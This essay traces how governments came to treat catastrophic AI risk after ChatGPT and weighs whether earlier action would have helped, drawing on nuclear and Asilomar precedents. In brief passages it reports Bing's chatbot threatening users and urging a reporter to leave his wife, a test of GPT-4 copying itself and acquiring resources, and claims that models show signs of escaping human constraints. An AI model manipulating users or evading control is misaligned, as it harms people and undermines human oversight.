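ChatGPT surprised ministers more than specialists, but many specialists had also underestimated the pace of progress. Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues in 2016 expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do this in 2022. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) notes that the advances in generative AI surprised even some experts.

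When AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in autumn 2023, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, about 12 years earlier than in the summer 2022 survey. That date had moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022. But the median estimate of the chance that the result would be extremely bad was still 5%.

Geoffrey Hinton also changed his mind about the danger. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about it, and told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. He no longer thought so, mainly because he had come to believe that digital systems might learn better than brains do. Copies of a model can each train on different data and share what they learn almost instantly, while people have to explain things to each other in words. Language models also seemed to hold far more knowledge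 than any person, with far fewer connections than a human brain. Another sign of progress that impressed him was a Google model, announced in April 2022, months before ChatGPT, that could explain why a joke was funny.

Yoshua Bengio has said that ChatGPT led him to rethink his views on AI over the following winter. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that human-level AI, which he had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades. He feared this would leave too little time to work out how to control it. He has also said that thinking about his children and grandson made the danger hard to ignore.

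They saw ChatGPT's abilities as a sign that much more capable systems might come soon, and combined this with the older argument that people might be unable to control such systems. Neither claimed that ChatGPT itself was about to escape human control. Their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun knew the same technology and argument but called the fear of AI taking over ridiculous.

### Bing, GPT-4 and the letters

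Other events in early 2023 added to ChatGPT's effect. In February, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine, Bing. Within days it had sent threatening messages to some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations. The chatbot couldn't act on its threats, but it gave the public a vivid example of AI behaving in ways its maker did not want.

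OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. The company considered it much more capable than the model behind ChatGPT (Kahn 2023, *OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored near the top 10% of test takers, while the earlier model had scored near the bottom 10%. For officials who had only recently discovered chatbots, this was evidence that AI was still improving quickly. OpenAI also reported that outside researchers had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. GPT-4 failed, but the test showed that a leading company took the possibility seriously.

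The Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March, which asked for a pause of at least six months, soon came up in the British Parliament. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems are safe. AP wrote that the "sci-fi scenario" of runaway robots "started sounding a lot less far-fetched" after the extinction statement at the end of May.

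The British government's announcements help to separate these effects. On 29 March, four months after ChatGPT's release, ministers published a white paper that proposed leaving AI mostly to existing regulators and mentioned existential risk only in passing. On 24 May, Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the government's statement afterwards referred to existential threats. He announced the summit two weeks later.

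Ministers had plenty of time to react to ChatGPT before the white paper, but GPT-4 and the pause letter came just before it, too late to influence it much. Their interest in existential risk therefore seems to owe more to GPT-4, the letter, Hinton's resignation and their contacts with the companies than to ChatGPT. These came too close together for their effects to be separated from one another. The extinction statement, published on 30 May, may have strengthened the government's new position but came too late to have started it.

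### How a chatbot became a warning about extinction

At first, ChatGPT often led governments to worry about things other than catastrophic risk. Italy's data protection authority restricted it in March 2023 over privacy concerns. That May in Hiroshima, G7 leaders started a joint process on generative AI, which ChatGPT had put on their agenda. The topics they listed included copyright, transparency and disinformation, but not extinction.

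A capable chatbot is only partial evidence of extinction risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 5% chance that AGI would cause extinction if it were built. The official's estimate of the risk from AGI built by 2050 is then 20% of 5%, or 1%. If ChatGPT persuades the official that the chance of AGI by 2050 is 60%, that estimate rises to 3%. But an official who thinks AGI would be harmless will still put the risk at zero, however impressive the chatbot is. Changing that official's mind requires an argument that people might not be able to control AGI, or trust in someone who accepts that argument.

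In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate while politicians were relatively silent, and that the debate had become more focused on risk in recent years. The study covers only Sweden, but in Britain, too, Hinton and other researchers spoke out before the prime minister did.

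In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) gives more weight to how people described the technology. She found that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to descriptions of AI as a threat to humanity. Technology companies may have influenced those descriptions. In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024) applied Kingdon's model and treated ChatGPT as a focusing event that increased the political influence of the largest companies. Their study is about who gained power, so it doesn't show that companies invented the fear of extinction. But Sunak's meeting with three company heads illustrates the access that companies had.

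The scientists had spoken before without much effect on governments. Hinton and Bengio both signed the open letter of 2015, although it was much milder than what they said in 2023. Their later warnings probably had more effect partly because officials could by then use the technology themselves.

In spring 2023, some AI governance researchers proposed the term "risk awareness moment" for the point at which concern about extreme AI risks becomes high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. This idea fits 2023 better than that of a single focusing event, because such a moment can result from several events, including warnings from influential people as well as the behaviour of AI systems. But the definition is demanding, and 2023 may not have met it. Laboratories did not pause after the March letter, and governments that hold a summit may still be far from willing to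 stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

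## Whether earlier attention would have helped or backfired

When governments took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023, companies were already competing hard to build more capable systems. Governments might have been better prepared if they had started in 2017 or 2019. But many of the people most worried about AI believed then that early government attention would do more harm than good, and they may have been right.

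### What advocates could have asked for

Early attention could have meant anything from one sentence to a treaty, and the likely results differ a great deal. Four requests were realistic, in that each could have gone to a body that was already working on AI or was being set up to do so:

- In 2017, G7 ministers could have added a sentence about keeping AI under human control to their declaration.
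- In 2019, the OECD could have adopted the clause on overriding and safely decommissioning AI systems that it added in 2024.
- In 2019 or 2020, the founders of the Global Partnership on AI could have given one working group the job of tracking AI progress and watching for systems that were becoming harder to control.
- In 2019, the Council of Europe could have written loss of control into the mandate for its AI treaty.

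The G7's 2017 and 2018 texts could have included a sentence on catastrophic AI risk. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the ministers' 2017 declaration had an annex on "human centric" AI. In 2018, G7 leaders promised to encourage industry to address safety and "potential misuse", along with bias and liability.

Granting the first two requests would have taken almost no money or effort, but probably would have changed little on its own. Companies could have ignored a sentence on control as easily as they could ignore the leaders' promise of 2018. The sentence would mainly have given officials a reason to ask for staff and money. A working group would have provided some staff directly, so of the four requests, it was probably the most useful one that governments might have granted.

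### How long the work would have taken

The usual argument for starting early is that international work is slow. Japan proposed AI principles to the G7 in April 2016, and the OECD adopted its own 37 months later. ChatGPT came out about 30 months after GPT-3. If governments had started when GPT-3 came out and worked at the OECD's pace, they would have finished in July 2023, more than seven months after ChatGPT's release.

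| Text | Start | Finish | Months | Latest start to finish before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles | April 2016 | May 2019 | 37 | October 2019 |
| Council of Europe treaty, until it opened for signature | May 2019 | September 2024 | 64 | July 2017 |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 | June 2022 |

The third case, the G7's voluntary code, weakens the argument. The code covered the risk of models that copy themselves, and governments agreed on it in five months because their leaders wanted it. A non-binding text therefore doesn't need years of preparation, but a treaty does, and so does building a team of people who understand the subject.

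Britain announced £100 million early in 2023 for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. According to MacCarthy's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), the British and American institutes tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release in late 2024. Going from funding to testing was quick for a government, but it still took well over a year, even with strong political support and plenty of money. A smaller team that started in 2019 might have had some testing methods ready by the time GPT-3 arrived.

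Some researchers have drawn similar lessons from nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. In one, Toby Ord pointed out that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. He expected a laboratory close to powerful AI to have rivals close behind, leaving it little time for research on control, so he rejected putting off that research until the last moment. In another, Ding found that when the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with Russia and China, sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. Officials who had been meeting since 2019 might have had more of that trust.

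France's reversal on the EU's AI Act is some evidence that rules are easier to agree on before a commercial race. In late 2023, about 18 months after proposing obligations for developers of general-purpose AI, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules and calling for voluntary self-regulation. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former minister for digital affairs, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral" if compliance cost too much. President Macron had supported start-ups since 2017, as Kraus points out, so France might have turned against any rule once it became expensive. But the most obvious change was that France now had a company to protect, since the president and the draft law were the same.

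### The Collingridge dilemma

The French case fits a problem that David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (Collingridge, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation*, 2025). Once people know enough about its effects to say what should change, so many businesses and institutions depend on it that changing it has become slow and expensive.

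Control was not easy in 2019, however. According to the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, controlling a risk takes technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. In 2019 few companies would have fought a rule on AGI, but officials had little technical competence on the subject and almost no public support.

Loss of control is also an extreme case of the second half of the dilemma, because people can usually fix an entrenched technology at great expense, but not one they no longer control. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly argues that when risks spread quickly through complex systems, early action on limited information may prevent the harm, while later, better-informed action may no longer work.

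Collingridge thought people could manage the dilemma by favoring technologies and decisions that they can correct later. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) warns that this isn't always enough. For example, large quantum computers could break much of today's encryption, and adaptability would not fully remove that danger. The same is true of AI if a dangerous system arrives before anyone has revised the rules.

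Collingridge favored decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. By that standard, a working group to track AI progress was a good choice. If fears of losing control of AI had proved unfounded, governments could have closed the group, having paid only a few salaries. A detailed treaty would have failed that standard, because its parties would have had to agree on every correction.

The EU's AI Act shows how quickly early rules can need correcting. Within seven months of the original proposal, governments were adding provisions on general-purpose AI, which was fairly easy because the Act was still a draft. Early rules can also cover too much. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace reached too far.

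### How early attention could have done harm

Early alarm in the G7 could have persuaded rival states that AI would be decisive. A warning that AI might escape human control also implies that AI will be extremely powerful, and a military planner might remember only the claim about power. But China and Russia had already made clear in 2017 that they considered AI important, so a sentence from the G7 in 2019 would have told them little.

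Earlier warnings could have harmed the subject's reputation more than those that followed ChatGPT. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how some advocates lost credibility in that later period. They emphasised the danger that AI would help terrorists make pathogens, because it made the risk easy to picture, but later evidence suggested that the models of the time gave only limited help. A minister who had warned of loss of control in 2017 would have waited much longer for supporting evidence. By 2020 most people would have seen better translation and some impressive games, and the minister would have looked foolish. Leicht adds that rules for future technology impose costs immediately, while their benefit is that disasters don't happen.

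Earlier attention could also have made the subject partisan. By 2025 some US Republicans thought "AI safety" was a euphemism for left-wing social policy, partly because people also used the term for work on misinformation and diversity. This was a real danger in 2019, since a sentence on control would most obviously have gone into a text that also dealt with fairness. But the first Trump administration accepted the OECD's principles, including fairness. It was much less likely to accept anything that looked like a new international obligation. In that term, Trump left or moved to leave the Paris climate agreement, the Iran nuclear deal and the World Health Organization.

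### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the best-known precedent for a treaty on AGI. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied it in *International Control of Powerful Technology* for lessons about technologies such as AI.

In 1944, before the bomb existed, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling the technology, but no agreement resulted. In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, experts advising the State Department produced a detailed plan for a UN authority that would own the world's uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

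President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present a plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch made the terms much harsher. Under his terms, no country could veto the punishment of violators, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its resources at the start, and the United States would keep its bombs until a late stage. Five days after he presented the plan in June, the Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. In the final vote that December, ten members supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

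Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to attack. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected to keep it for years. One war plan assumed it would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as two equally strong powers or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

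Governments took the 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy seriously because a world war had just ended and two bombs had destroyed two cities, but the proposals still failed. This weakens the case that an early treaty on AGI was possible, since in 2019 no one could point to any comparable harm from AI. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

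But the failure doesn't seem to have prevented later agreements. In 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, which *You Need to Know About the Baruch Plan* describes as much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. Serious talks on limiting the spread of nuclear weapons began in 1965 and led to a treaty in 1968, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. According to one work Hatz reviewed, this treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. If so, its timing depended on a change in their interests, and the early attempt neither hastened nor prevented the treaty.

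Alarm about the bomb led several American generals, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, to argue for threatening or using force before the Soviet Union had atomic weapons. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. People who believe a technology could end civilisation may want to cooperate with a rival, but they may also want to attack it first.

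### The Asilomar conference

Molecular biologists had more success with a danger that turned out to be almost nonexistent. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to combine bacterial genes with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague pointed out that the combined DNA might get into bacteria that live in the human gut, and Berg eventually decided not to continue. New methods soon made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and all of them complied.

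About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. They left a few experiments off limits. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, adopted the rules for federally supported laboratories the next day.

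*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) concludes that the dangers were probably close to non-existent, which makes Asilomar a useful test of how much harm a false alarm does. In this case the harm was considerable. Fredrickson describes half a decade of angry hearings, draft laws and attempts to stop the research in court, and says the rules were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, thought that worry about engineered organisms had also distracted from natural ones, which made better weapons. But the research went ahead, the NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in, and laboratories generally became safer. The scientists had chosen precautions they could later undo, much as Collingridge would recommend.

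Asilomar is a poor guide to acting on distant risks, though. The scientists there were dealing with experiments they could already do. Grace looked for signs that they had prepared for anything fifteen or more years away and found almost none. In 2019 most AI researchers thought AGI was more than fifteen years away. The NIH could also require grant recipients to follow the rules, whereas no public body had similar power over AI companies that paid for their own research.

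Diplomats also had little to do with the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that scientists ran it, while states negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later. A European scientific organisation helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025). In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the conference's real legacy as the idea that scientists should govern themselves, and the participants did partly want to head off government regulation. An Asilomar for AI in 2019 might have produced useful rules for laboratories without putting anything on an intergovernmental agenda.

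### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments eventually turned their attention to catastrophic AI risk, and what followed is a partial test of whether attention backfires. The early results seemed to support the view that it does. The February 2025 summit in Paris was mainly about economic opportunity, and the American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that "the AI future will not be won by handwringing about safety". Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States also dropped "safety" from its institute's name. Kraus noticed that the word "safety" did not appear in the G7 leaders' statement on AI and prosperity that summer.

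MacCarthy thought that talk of extinction had distracted governments from real dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He also wrote that policymakers were embarrassed to endorse "science-fiction fears" but afraid to dismiss them, and had settled on "AI safety" as a conveniently vague term. If he is right, policymakers still feared ridicule after the Bletchley summit.

Even before Paris, Leicht had concluded that the policy window after ChatGPT was "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". California's bill on catastrophic risks had failed and left behind an organised opposition, which he expected to be more effective next time. He thought advocates should have concentrated on building institutions such as the safety institutes, which had met much less resistance than binding rules, and waited until the dangers were more tangible before trying to pass laws. He admitted that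 this advice is less persuasive if AI could become very dangerous suddenly, without smaller accidents as a warning.

This backlash is only weak evidence about what would have happened in 2019. Kraus attributes the shift mainly to the Trump administration, along with competition with China, lobbying by industry and AI's commercial success. OpenAI said in 2025 that its annual revenue had passed $10 billion. In 2019 hardly any company had income from advanced AI to defend, so a proposal would have met less opposition, but it would also have had much less support because the public had not yet used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

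The institutes survived under their new names and kept testing models. That is some reason to think a small group to track AI progress, if one had been founded in 2019, could have survived a change in political mood.

### The return of the subject in 2026

The retreat was short. In July 2025 Brookings called the retreat "all to the good" for the time being, arguing that there was plenty of time and no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

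In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws for the leading laboratories that would let governments block risky training and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. The same month Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

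The backlash of 2025 did not discredit the subject for long, which counts against the fear that a premature warning in 2019 would have ruined its reputation for good. But people returned to the subject largely because AI had become much more capable, and they might have taken it up at the same time even if nobody had mentioned it before. A failed attempt in 2019 might also have made governments slower to act in 2023.

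The American response is more informative about 2019, because Trump was also president then. On 19 November 2026, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). If he took that position when AI was far more capable and company heads were asking for rules, his first administration would almost certainly have refused a binding treaty on a hypothetical danger.

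His opposition to regulation is less relevant to a working group that would only have measured AI progress. Obama's White House had recommended such tracking in 2016. Officials in both Washington and Beijing could have read the group's reports, and if the group had failed, it would most likely have been because they chose not to.
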